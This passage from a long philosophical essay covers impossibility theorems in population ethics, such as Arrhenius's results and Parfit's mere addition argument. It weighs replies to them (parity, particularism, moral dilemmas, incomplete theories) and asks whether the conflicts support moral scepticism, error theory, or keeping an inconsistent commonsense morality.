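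Chappell answered that the urn provides a procedure for deciding, whereas decision theorists want a criterion for which gambles are worth taking. Suppose you use the urn and stop at nine tickets. That doesn't settle whether a tenth would be better, and you would have taken the tenth if the ball had been black. Chappell would also stop somewhere, but finds it puzzling how to justify refusing one more ticket. The critic is right that a person can behave sensibly without solving the paradox. But Beckstead and Thomas's theorem is about how prospects rank, and if someone who uses the urn ranks prospects at all, their ranking is still reckless, timid or non-transitive.

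The critic's objection to population ethics is similar. The critic accepts that some worlds are better than others, but sees no reason to believe in one impartial ranking of all worlds by total welfare that applies in every context. The critic has judgements about particular worlds and asks to see two that conflict. For many people, a conflict is easy to find. If you think that each of the twenty rounds in Parfit's mere addition argument improves the world, and that the last world is worse than the first, you have 21 judgements that together contradict transitivity, and none of them requires a ranking of all worlds. A person who has considered only a few worlds may well be consistent, but mainly because nobody has asked them about the others.

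### What the proofs assume

Critics of the results usually object to one of four assumptions: that a theory must rank every pair of options, that "better than" is transitive, that we can compare different people's welfare, or that general principles determine every verdict. Not all of the results need these assumptions.

| Result | Must all pairs be comparable? | Must "better than" be transitive? | Comparisons needed |
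| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mere addition argument | No | Yes | How much people gain and lose |
| Arrhenius's theorems | No | Yes, except in the versions about choice | Which lives are better |
| Spectrum argument | No | Yes | Which harms are worse |
| Ticket theorem | No | Yes | Which prizes are better |
| Cowen's swamping argument | Yes | Yes | Amounts of utility |
| Conflict about infinite populations | No | No | Which lives are better or equally good |

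Arrhenius's theorems assume much less than critics tend to suppose. The theorem in *An impossibility theorem in population axiology with weak ordering assumptions* requires only that some lives be comparable, and doesn't require anyone to say how much better one life is than another. It also leaves room for values such as fairness, liberty and virtue, because the populations it compares differ only in size and welfare. It applies to any theory on which welfare matters at least when everything else is equal. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem also allows the welfare of two good lives to be incomparable.

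A theory that leaves some outcomes unranked doesn't escape these theorems, because each condition requires a verdict on the cases it covers. Arrhenius would need to assume completeness (that any two outcomes can be ranked) only if he inferred "B is at least as good as A" from "A is not better than B", and he never does. His *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* shows that the theorems don't need transitivity either if they are about what one ought to choose.

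Arrhenius's results also apply to moral theories without general principles, because he counts any transitive relation between populations as a ranking, whether it comes from a formula or from a wise judge who considered each pair separately. The assumption that morality has general principles matters more in the trolley cases, where the difficulty is to find a principle that explains the usual verdicts.

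### Values with no common measure

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin famously defended the view that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures them. He didn't think this made utilitarian reasoning useless. In a remark that McLaughlin quotes in *Getting on a different train*, Berlin wrote that utilitarian solutions are "sometimes wrong, but, I suspect, more often beneficent".

Cowen came to a similar view after publishing the argument about swamping. In an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, Cowen said that utilitarianism works well for medium-sized questions such as rent control and tariffs, but badly for how to live one's life or what to do about infinite value. Cowen doesn't expect another theory to resolve the hard cases, because "there are limits to moral reasoning". MacAskill replied that we should be more ambitious. McLaughlin sides with Cowen and borrows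 the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that insisting on a line somewhere can be principled even when there is no principled place to draw it.

Restricting a theory's domain avoids Cowen's argument, which requires all outcomes to be comparable. But rent control and tariffs are easy cases partly because they have little effect on how many people will ever live. Climate policy may have a large effect, and governments have to choose one even though philosophers haven't agreed on the limits of moral reasoning.

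Incommensurability by itself also doesn't block the arguments, as Chang explains in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*. Writing a best-selling novel may be better for you than watching a sitcom, even if no common unit measures their value. If we can rank worlds without a common unit, each world in Parfit's sequence could still be better than the one before.

The sequence would stop if two neighbouring worlds were incomparable, meaning that no relation of value held between them, but Chang finds this implausible. Suppose P contains many people with comfortable lives, and Q contains 50% more people, all with very slightly worse lives. A third world with as many people as Q, all as well off as those in P, would be clearly better than P. It would differ from Q only in that its people were very slightly better off. It would be strange if such a small difference made Q incomparable with P.

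Chang's own solution is that P and Q are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang (2002) had defended this idea in *The possibility of parity*, with examples such as the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Perhaps neither career is better, but they don't seem equally good, because a slightly higher salary for accountants wouldn't make accounting the better career. Since parity isn't transitive, a sequence of worlds, each on a par with the one before, doesn't lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

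According to Chang, Arrhenius assumes that if two things are comparable, one must be better than the other or they must be equally good. But if two populations are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, and Arrhenius's definition of a ranking already allows this. Parity therefore offers a reason to reject one of his conditions rather than a way to keep them all.

The rejection is also quite drastic. If some number of people would make Q better than P, we could restart the argument with that number. So at some point in the sequence, ten million people must be on a par with any number of people, even trillions, who are very slightly worse off. This resembles the difficulty of drawing a line between serious and minor harms.

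Parfit similarly proposed, in the last paper he finished, that worlds might be only "imprecisely" comparable when a gain in numbers or equality comes with a loss of the best things in life, such as art and deep friendship. Arrhenius replies in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that some of the trades involve no such loss. In one step, people at welfare levels 101 and 95 all move to 99. Any loss of the best things for the first group could come with a larger gain for the second. Or everyone might keep the same good things and share pain more equally.

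Even a life barely worth living could include the best things. Arrhenius imagines one with sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering. If enough lives like that are better than a smaller number of excellent lives, then the same number of drab lives, each very slightly better overall, must be better still. To block this argument, Parfit would have to reject the first comparison, even though nobody in it goes without love or art. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz later developed Parfit's idea by allowing incommensurability to come in degrees, but Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) argue in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* that this version avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only with serious drawbacks.

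### Expecting exceptions to every principle

Particularists think that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but perhaps not if they stole it from a library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* quotes David McNaughton's summary of particularism, that "there is no such thing as moral theory" if a theory is a set of principles. Williams sometimes accepted the particularist label and, according to the encyclopedia's main entry, *Bernard Williams* (2006), thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory.

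Particularism is a good answer to the trolley problem. Particularists expect no principle to fit every case, so they won't be troubled that Foot's and Thomson's principles don't. Particularism works less well against the theorems. A particularist who compares populations one pair at a time, without violating transitivity, still produces a ranking of the kind Arrhenius discusses, and that ranking has to break one of the conditions.

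Particularists can say that this is the sort of exception they expect. But in the library case, we can point to the theft as the reason for the exception. In Parfit's sequence, every round makes the same proportional change, and it's hard to see what would make the twelfth round an exception if the eleventh wasn't. A similar sequence also starts from every population of excellent lives, and the particularist needs an exception in each. So many exceptions begin to suggest a general principle that nobody has stated.

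### Dilemmas without contradiction

Another possibility is that morality sometimes makes demands that nobody can meet. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will be killed, and says that both will die if she refuses. She seems to have an equally strong duty to save each child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains why this isn't yet a contradiction. Having a duty to save her son contradicts not having that duty, but it doesn't contradict having a duty to save her daughter, even though she can't save both.

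Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises. A rule that parents must save their children passes this test, because in some possible worlds no parent ever has to choose which child to save. Williams argued similarly that the world, not logic, prevents people from meeting both obligations when two conflict.

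A contradiction follows if we add two principles. According to "ought implies can", people are obliged to do only what they can. According to agglomeration, someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Sophie has a duty to save each child, so agglomeration implies that she ought to save both. But she can't save both, so "ought implies can" implies that she has no such obligation.

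Williams rejected agglomeration, since people in such a conflict think they ought to do *each* act, not that they ought to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, thinks this goes too far. Suppose Smith must by law either fight in the army or do alternative service, and as a pacifist ought not to fight. We naturally conclude that Smith ought to do the alternative service, but we can only reach this conclusion by combining the two obligations. Beirlaen would therefore let obligations combine only when a person can fulfil both, which gives the right result for both Smith and Sophie.

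A different argument against dilemmas is harder to answer. It assumes that no act is both required and forbidden, and that if an act is required, so is whatever it necessarily involves. If Sophie is required to save each child, she is also required not to save her daughter, since saving her son involves not saving her daughter. Saving her daughter would then be both required and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the second assumption, although it seems fairly basic.

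If dilemmas are possible, a theory could accept Arrhenius's theorem about choice and say that sometimes every available future is wrong to choose. It would pass Marcus's test, because there are possible worlds where nobody faces that choice. But allowing dilemmas doesn't help with the theorems about which populations are better. If a theory implies that one population is worse than another and also at least as good, the two claims can't both be true in any possible world. A theory on which every option is wrong also doesn't help a person who has to pick one, so it has the same practical defect as a theory with a gap.

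### Silence and the need to act

To see whether incomplete theories do better, consider an example. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have explored critical-level views that use a range of thresholds instead of a single one. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10, and one population is better than another only if it scores higher on every threshold in the range. These are the scores at the two ends:

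| Population | Threshold 0 | Threshold 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 90 million |
| 1 trillion people at 1.15 | 1.15 trillion | −8.85 trillion |
| 1 million people at −100 and 201 million at 1 | 101 million | −1.9 billion |

The trillion barely good lives score higher than the million excellent ones at one end and lower at the other, so neither population is better and the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But the same is true of the population with a million terrible lives. Unlike the total view, this view doesn't rank that population above the million excellent lives, but it still implies that the excellent lives are not better. Most people would find that very hard to accept.

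Widening the range makes this worse. If it covered every good life, a utopia would be no better than a lifeless rock, which is Chappell's objection to the view that adding happy lives is always neutral. Raising the bottom of the range to 5 would make the population with excellent lives better than the one with terrible lives. But adding one person at −100 would then be better than adding 106 people at 4, which is the Sadistic Conclusion.

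An unfinished theory is different from one that implies two outcomes are incomparable. The unfinished theory doesn't yet imply anything false, and someone might add the right verdict later. The other theory already implies that the excellent population isn't better. This conflicts with a firm intuition, though less badly than the opposite ranking would.

Suppose an official must bring about one of the two populations. If incomparability means either choice is permissible, the official may choose the million terrible lives. If it means neither choice is permissible, the official will act wrongly whichever they choose. If the theory doesn't specify which, it offers no guidance on a choice that almost everyone thinks is easy.

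We could add a rule for such cases, such as choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. The official would then choose the excellent lives, with a lowest score of 90 million. But in a choice between adding 23 people at 5 and adding one person at −100, both options score lowest at a threshold of 10, and under the rule the official would have to add the terrible life. The view avoided the Sadistic Conclusion by leaving these options unranked, but adding the rule brings it back as a verdict about what to do.

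McMahan's suspicion was about complete and coherent theories, which may suggest that a theory could avoid monstrous implications by leaving some questions open. A more defensible version of the claim has two parts. The first, which Arrhenius proved, is that no transitive ranking of populations, complete or incomplete, satisfies all of his conditions. The second, which rests on the record so far, is that every theory philosophers have worked out in enough detail to guide choices about numbers, harm and risk either gives a verdict that conflicts with a very firm and widely shared intuition or fails to give one that such an intuition requires.

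## Do the conflicts show that moral beliefs are unreliable or untrue?

Some philosophers who study these conflicts have considered whether moral beliefs in general are unreliable, or whether none of them is true. Either conclusion would be more drastic than rejecting a particular theory. The two claims are different, since an unreliable method can still produce some true beliefs.

### How much confidence a theorem removes

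Since the five conditions of Arrhenius's 2011 theorem can't all be true, a person who is equally confident in them can be at most 80 per cent sure of each. To be that sure, they must be certain that exactly one condition is false. If they think there is a 10 per cent chance that two are false, the expected number of true conditions drops from 4 to 3.9, and the limit falls to 78 per cent. But the proof also relies on transitivity. Someone who doubts transitivity can count it as a sixth claim, which raises the limit to five sixths, or about 83 per cent.

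So nobody can reasonably be 99 per cent sure of every condition. But this limit applies only to the conditions. A person can accept it and remain as sure as ever that cruelty is wrong, unless some further argument links that belief to the conditions.

### Arrhenius's sceptical argument

In the 2011 paper, Arrhenius wrote that consistency is arguably necessary for moral justification, so we seem forced to conclude that no moral theory can be justified. But that conclusion follows only if we can't reject any of the five conditions. The theorem shows that our considered beliefs are inconsistent, not that every moral theory is. The total view, for example, is consistent and breaks only one condition, so it could be justified if there were good enough reason to reject that condition.

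Moberger quotes a fuller version of the argument from Arrhenius's book manuscript. People have considered the beliefs behind the conditions about as carefully as they could, yet at least one of those beliefs is false. If even our best moral intuitions are unreliable, we have reason to doubt all the others. Unlike most arguments for moral scepticism, this one doesn't depend on how much people disagree or on where their moral beliefs come from.

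Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, grants that the theorems might lead people to nihilism, the view that moral questions have no correct answers, but he presents this as a challenge to overcome, not as his own view. He calls nihilism "only one of many possible conclusions" and finds it very hard to accept, because it implies that we do nothing wrong if we waste the earth's resources and leave future people in misery.

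### Broken sums and losing tickets

If a mathematician proved that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 can't both be true, we would have no idea what had gone wrong, and we would stop trusting arithmetic. Moberger contrasts this with a lottery that has a trillion tickets and one winner. We can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose. These trillion beliefs can't all be true, but all except one are, so they are reliable despite being inconsistent.

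The number of claims can't fully explain the difference, since a proof that the sums from 1 + 1 = 2 up to 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 can't all be true would be just as alarming. Moberger argues that we know in advance that our reasons for expecting a lottery ticket to lose are inconclusive, and we understand exactly why one of these beliefs turns out false. Our reasons for believing that 2 + 2 = 4, however, seem conclusive. On this account, a conflict threatens a whole class of intuitions only if the conflicting claims have survived scrutiny, are about equally compelling, and seem to rest on conclusive reasons. Moberger knows of no impossibility theorem in population ethics whose conditions meet this standard.

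The lottery shows that inconsistency alone isn't evidence of general unreliability. But the comparison makes the five conditions look more reliable than they are, because only one in a trillion beliefs about the tickets is false, whereas at least one of the five conditions is.

The 21 conflicting judgements in Parfit's mere addition argument are more like a lottery, since average confidence in them can be as high as 20/21, or about 95 per cent. But learning that ticket 7 won would make us certain that ticket 8 lost, whereas learning that round 7 makes the world worse should make us less sure of our judgement about round 8, because the same reasoning supports both judgements.

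### Principles that are nearly true

One of Arrhenius's conditions could be false but nearly true, like Newtonian mechanics. Physicists had no reason to doubt that apples fall when they found that Newtonian mechanics was false. Similarly, Moberger argues, someone who doesn't know which condition to reject can still trust their judgement when comparing Sweden's population today with its population during the Black Death in 1350.

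One could object that the exceptions don't look isolated. A chain of plausible steps leads from any population of excellent lives to a vast population of drab ones, so every such chain must contain a false step. But the failures of Newtonian mechanics are also systematic, and they are large only in conditions such as speeds close to that of light. The objection's strength therefore depends on whether the moral exceptions are similarly far from the cases people usually judge. There is a fair chance that they are, because Arrhenius's proof uses long series of repeated trades and enormous numbers of barely good lives.

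Moberger also argues that the conditions aren't equally plausible, using Arrhenius's third theorem as an example. One of its conditions is that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding any number of bad ones. Another, Quality Addition, is that adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of barely good ones. Quality Addition is much more controversial, and total utilitarians already reject it. If it turned out to be false, most people wouldn't be dumbfounded. They could conclude that they are bad at imagining huge numbers, or that they picture a barely good life as worse than it is.

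This reply is weaker against the 2011 theorem, which replaces Quality Addition with a weaker condition that rules out little more than the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarians reject that condition too, so it still isn't as certain as 2 + 2 = 4. But Moberger's standard may be too demanding. If two of a laboratory's best thermometers disagreed by ten degrees, the staff would reasonably trust the cheaper ones less, even though nobody thought thermometer readings were as certain as arithmetic. They would worry much less if the disagreement occurred in a furnace far hotter than the thermometers were built to measure. The sceptical argument therefore depends on how much the cases in the theorems resemble the ones we care about.

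### Free will and the spread of doubt

If the sceptical argument worked, it would apply well beyond ethics. Moberger illustrates this with five claims about free will, adapted from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Free will here means the ability to do something other than what one does.

1. If the past and the laws of nature determine everything people do, they have no free will.
2. If chance plays a part in what people do, they still have no free will.
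3. If free will is impossible in both cases, it doesn't exist.
4. Without free will, nobody is morally responsible for anything.
5. People are sometimes morally responsible.

These can't all be true. Since the third is trivial, average confidence in the other four can be no higher than 75 per cent. Yet philosophers who work on free will usually treat the conflict as a puzzle to solve, rather than concluding that their intuitions are worthless. Harry Frankfurt, for example, attacked the fourth claim with a counterexample in which a person acts on their own initiative, while somebody else stands ready to force the same act if the person hesitates. The person seems responsible despite being unable to do otherwise. Philosophers still argue about the example.

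A sceptic could accept the comparison and distrust intuitions throughout philosophy. Moberger partly agrees, granting that we can't be as confident in most philosophical positions as in well-established science. The comparison shows that ethics is no worse off than other branches of philosophy, so it will reassure only people who think those branches are reasonably sound.

In *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, Cowie gives a reason to expect conflicts in other areas of ethics too. Trolley cases and population ethics are arguably the two areas that moral philosophers have tested most rigorously in the last forty years, and they are also where the conflicts are most obvious, so equally careful work elsewhere might reveal more. Cowie admits that the sample is small and that there may be selection effects. Philosophers probably study these areas so closely because the cases are puzzling.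 People have also argued about slavery for centuries, and the judgement that it is wrong has only become firmer.

Selection matters for the theorems too, because Arrhenius looked for five moral beliefs that conflicted rather than picking five at random. If a person has a thousand firm moral beliefs, the theorem is compatible with 999 of them being true.

The conflicts cast doubt on more than beliefs about enormous populations. Huemer's problem about the two dials involves only two prisoners, and philosophers' verdicts on a trolley that threatens five people depend on which case they read first. A better way to identify doubtful beliefs is to ask whether giving them up would help to resolve any of the conflicts. Giving up Non-Elitism would resolve one, as would giving up the usual verdict about the bystander at the switch, but giving up the belief that it is wrong to humiliate people for fun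 would resolve none. So we have good reason to be less sure of sweeping principles and of verdicts about unusual trade-offs, but very little reason to doubt most everyday moral judgements.

### Is the concept of goodness incoherent?

Moral error theory is the view that no moral judgement is true. Its defenders usually argue from metaphysics, for instance that moral judgements can be true only if there are reasons that apply to people whatever they want, and that no such reasons exist. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* starts from Arrhenius's theorem instead. This has an advantage, because people can accept a proof of inconsistency without agreeing about metaphysics. But the theorem shows only that at least one of five claims is false, and error theorists need to show that no moral claim is true.

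Cowie rejects two ways of closing this gap. One compares the conditions to 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who didn't know that would presumably know no arithmetic, so perhaps someone who doesn't know the conditions has no moral knowledge. But this would show only that nobody *knows* any moral truths, not that there are none.

The other is to treat the conditions as the foundations that explain all other moral truths, so that a contradiction among them would undermine the rest. Cowie doubts that they are foundations, because a condition like Non-Elitism is too specific to explain the rest of morality in the way that utilitarianism could. Even if people ordinarily do treat the conditions as basic, this might be a mistake they could correct while keeping most of their moral beliefs.

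Cowie's preferred argument is about concepts. Nothing can be a round square, because the concept makes incompatible demands. The philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that some substantial moral claims are true because of the concepts in them, such as the claim that there is something wrong with humiliating others simply for pleasure. If someone denied this, we would be baffled and might wonder whether they meant the same thing by "wrong". Cowie thinks Arrhenius's conditions are equally good candidates for this kind of truth, because it would be just as baffling if someone denied that, other things being equal, a population is better if everyone in it is better off.

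Conceptual truths can't contradict one another, so the argument needs a conditional form. The concept of God may include benevolence, but this shows only that *if* God exists, God is benevolent. Similarly, the concept of goodness might show that if any outcome is better than another, all five conditions hold. Since they can't all hold, no outcome would be better than another. If goodness is central enough to morality, no moral judgement would be true either.

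An anonymous reviewer gave Cowie a good counterexample. Suppose that in some society the concept of a king includes appointment by God, and that there is no God. "The king has imposed a new tax" still seems true. Cowie replies that speakers can pick out the right man while saying something false about him, as when someone says "the man drinking the martini" about a man whose glass contains water. But people who stopped believing in divine appointment dropped that part of the concept and kept the rest, rather than concluding that there had never been kings. Perhaps we could do the same with one of the five conditions.

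Cowie objects that we would then have to deny the condition itself, not just deny that it is a conceptual truth. This sounds intolerable in Cowie's main example, where we would deny that a population is better if everyone is better off. But we could instead reject the condition that total utilitarianism violates. Moberger finds it far-fetched that we could refute total utilitarianism just by understanding the word "good". Total utilitarians may be wrong, but they aren't confused in the way that someone looking for a round square is.

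Cowie also considers replacing goodness with a similar concept whose requirements are consistent. Even then, nothing would be good in the original sense. But if the new concept let us say nearly everything we wanted to say about poverty, pain and climate policy, the loss might not matter much.

Cowie calls the argument "doubly conditional", because it requires both that some substantial moral claims are conceptual truths and that some of those claims conflict. Moberger asks why anyone should trust a disputed theory of concepts more than the conviction that torture is bad for its victim. In a footnote to a later article, Cowie comes close to agreeing, suggesting that the argument may work better as a refutation of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view. This seems right, because if their view and the theorem together imply that nothing is bad, it is much easier to give up their view.

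### Does error theory only look worse?

The most common objection to error theory is that it implies it isn't true that the Holocaust was wrong. In *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, Cowie accepts that this is troubling but argues that rival theories have a similar problem. Error theorists don't think the Holocaust was permissible either, since they think nothing is permissible or impermissible. But people who believe in moral truths will have to accept some terrible claim as true, perhaps that a surgeon should cut up an innocent person for organs. Cowie concedes that error theory's implication may still be a bit worse, but thinks the theory's other advantages make up for it.

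Error theory conflicts with far more of our moral beliefs than any rival does, but Cowie replies that the number of conflicts isn't decisive. For example, a theory on which cottage cheese, burger cheese and cream cheese aren't really cheese is better than one on which the moon is cheese. This is true, but it doesn't help error theory much, because the wrongness of the Holocaust isn't a borderline case like cottage cheese.

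One of Kahn's objections to Cowie, in *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory* (2025), is that Cowie infers too much. If it is false that a population is *always* better when everyone is better off, it follows only that there is at least one exception, but Cowie infers the far more shocking claim that such a population is *never* better. The objection fits well with Moberger's point about principles that are nearly true. It helps less when the remaining premises imply something general, as in the spectrum argument, which implies that enough headaches outweigh any death. Kahn answers that premises with such a shocking implication are themselves open to doubt.

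In another objection, about trolley cases, Cowie borrows the philosopher Shelly Kagan's complaint that Kamm's principle relies on a technical distinction about causes that seems no more important than whether an act takes place on a Wednesday or a Sunday. Kahn replies that we have a clear intuition that the day of the week doesn't matter, whereas most people have no intuition about Kamm's distinction. If a principle based on the distinction gives the right verdicts, that is some evidence that the distinction matters. So accepting Kamm's principle may be surprising without being intolerable.

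Kahn's strongest objection is that error theorists face the same problems they attribute to others. If believers in moral truth have to reject some compelling claim, error theorists have to reject it too, along with every other moral claim. And if believers have to accept that pushing a man off a footbridge is permissible, error theorists have to accept that it isn't wrong. Cowie could reply that error theorists at least don't recommend pushing anyone, but they also can't say that pushing a man for fun is wrong.

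Kahn is less convincing in claiming that population ethics has almost nothing to do with ordinary moral judgement. Kahn's reason is that an ordinary person who heard one of Arrhenius's principles would ask you to repeat it. But most people would understand if you asked whether a million horrible lives and a vast number of drab ones could be better than a million excellent lives, and many would be appalled by the answer "yes". However, they would be less sure of their answer than they are that the Holocaust was wrong.

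### Attitudes instead of beliefs

Non-cognitivists think moral judgements are attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, rather than beliefs. Moberger reports Arrhenius's suggestion that the theorems might support this view. Attitudes can't contradict one another the way beliefs can, so a conflict among them matters mainly when it prevents us from acting on them. If the cases in the theorems are remote from real life, perhaps we needn't worry much about the conflict.

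Moberger finds this close to wishful thinking, since wanting to worry less isn't evidence that moral judgements are attitudes. Puzzles about teleportation and personal identity are just as remote from real life, but they don't show that judgements about identity are attitudes. It's also doubtful that the moral conflicts are so remote. Climate policy affects how many people will live and how well, so conflicts about population could matter in practice.

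These conflicts don't show that there are no moral facts, although McMahan thought they were the greatest challenge to moral realism. A realist already expects some moral beliefs to be false, and our beliefs can be inconsistent even if the facts are not. When two witnesses contradict each other about a robbery, we become less sure of what happened, but we don't conclude that there was no robbery. Realists who rely on intuitions as evidence should likewise be less sure which outcomes are better when those intuitions conflict.

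## Do the results justify keeping an inconsistent commonsense morality?

Commonsense morality seems to contradict itself. Many people accept that one death is less bad than enough slightly lesser harms, and accept each similar step down to headaches, but would never let someone die to prevent headaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* observes that we generally regard people who fall short of the demands of logic as rationally defective. But if every consistent theory has an intolerable verdict, a defender of commonsense can say that inconsistency is no worse than one of those verdicts. They can also ask why we should switch to a theory that is clearly wrong about some cases when commonsense seems right about each case taken singly.

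An inconsistent view still implies the intolerable verdict. Anyone who accepts the ten steps and the other premises of the spectrum argument is committed to saying that enough headaches are worse than a death, even if they never draw that conclusion. If they also deny it, they share this commitment with believers in full aggregation and contradict themselves as well. A defence of commonsense morality therefore needs to show that people can reasonably hold some beliefs without accepting everything that follows from them.

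### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes a case where holding inconsistent beliefs seems reasonable. An author believes every statement in a new book, but also believes that the book contains a mistake, because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each is sensible. If the book makes 500 independent claims and the author is 99 per cent sure of each, the chance that they are all true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Makinson says that philosophers, too, would be rash to claim that all their present views are correct, and honest to admit that some aren't.

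Makinson concludes that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the collection isn't, and that an author who wants a rational collection "must change them". This advice is hard to follow, because the author doesn't know which belief to change, and dropping one at random would probably remove a truth. *The Normative Role of Logic* (2009) lists this among the difficulties for any simple link between logic and rational belief: it is sometimes rational to keep beliefs one knows to be inconsistent, if one doesn't know how to remove the inconsistency.

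The preface paradox is a good model for a person's moral beliefs as a whole. Someone with a thousand moral convictions should expect a few to be false, and this is no reason to give up the rest. But the paradox is a poor model for specific conflicts such as the one in Arrhenius's theorem. An author can be 99 per cent sure of each claim in a book, whereas average confidence in Arrhenius's five conditions can't exceed 80 per cent, because at most four of them can be true. His theorem is more like a letter from a reader pointing out that the book dates a battle to 1415 on one page and 1416 on another. The author may not know which date is right, but should stop asserting both. The book could print both dates with a note that at least one is wrong. Similarly, a person could regard all five conditions as strong candidates while accepting that at least one is false, but that position is consistent.

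### Morality as a tool

A different defence gives up the idea that moral beliefs have to be true. Moberger quotes Shelly Kagan, who wrote to Larry Temkin that the inconsistencies would be much easier to accept without moral realism. If morality is just a tool that serves various purposes, Kagan suggested, "it might be that the best such tool is an inconsistent model". Temkin reports that neither of them is prepared to abandon realism for this reason.

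Niels Bohr's theory of the atom is an example of a useful inconsistent model. It held that electrons orbit the nucleus without radiating energy, but it also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron must radiate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes that physicists didn't draw arbitrary conclusions about electrons from the theory. It was very successful for a time, though about a dozen years later physicists replaced it with one that didn't have this inconsistency.

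How well an inconsistent morality works depends on what it is for. If it is meant to help neighbours live together, they mostly rely on familiar rules about promises and violence, and it does little harm if its principles conflict in a case involving a trillion possible people. But if it is also meant to help divide a hospital's budget, it isn't much use when it supports both sides of a dispute over the money.

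Giving up realism also doesn't let people act on all their values. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts may still want to give everyone equal consideration and to favour their friends, but they can't do both when a friend and a stranger need the last place in a lifeboat. Becoming consistent may even be more painful for them than for a realist. A realist can regard a dropped conviction as a mistake, but someone who believes morality consists only of what people care about has to give up something they cared about.

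### Intuitions from a smaller world

Evolution gives us a reason to expect our moral intuitions to conflict, whether or not there are moral facts. They developed partly because they helped our ancestors cooperate in small groups. Many selection pressures shaped them, some opposing others, so we have no reason to expect them to extend consistently to much larger numbers or more extreme trade-offs. For example, most people think that killing a child is terrible and that not having one is fine. But many also think that human extinction would be terrible even if it happened because everyone stopped having children.

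Moral concepts may also lack exact boundaries. Nobody expects to find a precise definition of "table" that settles whether a big flat rock on stilts is one, and there may be no precise definition of contentment or boredom either. People who find these points convincing sometimes conclude that no theory will give acceptable verdicts in every case while being simple, precise and free of arbitrary distinctions. They would rather relax those standards than accept every verdict of a theory that meets them.

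Some psychological evidence supports this picture. Cushman and Young (2009), in *The Psychology of Dilemmas and the Philosophy of Morality*, reviewed several cases in which distinct mental mechanisms produce conflicting answers to a moral dilemma, and each conflict matched a prominent dispute between moral theories. They suggest that key claims behind the theories ultimately come from these mechanisms. *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure* builds on this work to explain why philosophical dilemmas are so hard to resolve.

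This may well explain why the conflicts persist, but it doesn't show that we should keep both sides of them. A straight stick half in water looks bent but feels straight because sight and touch work differently, and nobody thinks we should believe it is both. If our intuitions developed in small groups, that is also a reason to distrust them about enormous populations. And ordinary judgement isn't inconsistent everywhere, since most participants in the study about bombing civilians traded off lives quite consistently.

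The evolutionary argument also supports arbitrariness more than inconsistency. One can always remove a contradiction by adding an exception, such as using one principle when fewer than a million lives are at stake and another when there are more. If the revised theory ranks populations transitively, it still has to break one of Arrhenius's conditions, but its defenders can try to place the exception among populations so large that nobody will ever have to choose between them. Someone who already thinks morality is untidy should find an arbitrary line easier to accept than a contradiction.

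### Keeping a contradiction from spreading

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. For example, suppose that pushing the heavy man off the footbridge is wrong, and also that it isn't wrong. The first claim implies that either pushing him is wrong or torture is harmless. The second claim rules out that pushing him is wrong, so torture is harmless.

People with inconsistent beliefs don't reason like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives an example from the philosopher Alan Weir. A political leader believes that war is always wrong because human life is sacred, but people will die unless her country goes to war. It would be absurd for her to think that, since she is going to war anyway, she may as well bomb civilians.

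Paraconsistent logics are systems in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Many of them reject the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". This blocks the proof about torture, but it also gives up an inference that detectives use whenever they eliminate a suspect. Other systems keep conflicting claims apart. The Polish logician Jaśkowski modelled one on a discussion in which people disagree and nobody combines all the claims made. In a related approach, people reason only from consistent subsets of their premises.

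People can use a paraconsistent logic without believing that contradictions are true. Engineers may want one for a database, for instance, so that a few conflicting entries don't lead to absurd answers. We may not need to change the logic at all. Pinto (1995) argues that even if having inconsistent beliefs isn't a fault in itself, we can still object when someone uses inconsistent premises in an argument.

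So it isn't a good reason to abandon commonsense morality that contradictions imply everything in classical logic. But blocking this implication doesn't resolve the original conflicts. In the spectrum argument, someone who reasons from consistent subsets can combine the ten steps with the other premises and conclude that enough headaches are worse than a death. Or they can combine the other premises with the denial of that conclusion and infer that at least one step is mistaken. They still need a reason to prefer one result to the other.

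### Acting on principles that collide

Contradictions are harder to live with in action than in belief. *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox* (Lissia and Sprenger 2024) illustrates this with two historians. Jay is in the position of Makinson's author. Laura is a perfectionist whose therapist advises her to put one deliberate mistake in her book. One mistake would do a long book little harm, and the exercise would probably help her. But each claim she considers seems too important to misreport. So she ought to report each claim correctly, but she ought not to report them all correctly.

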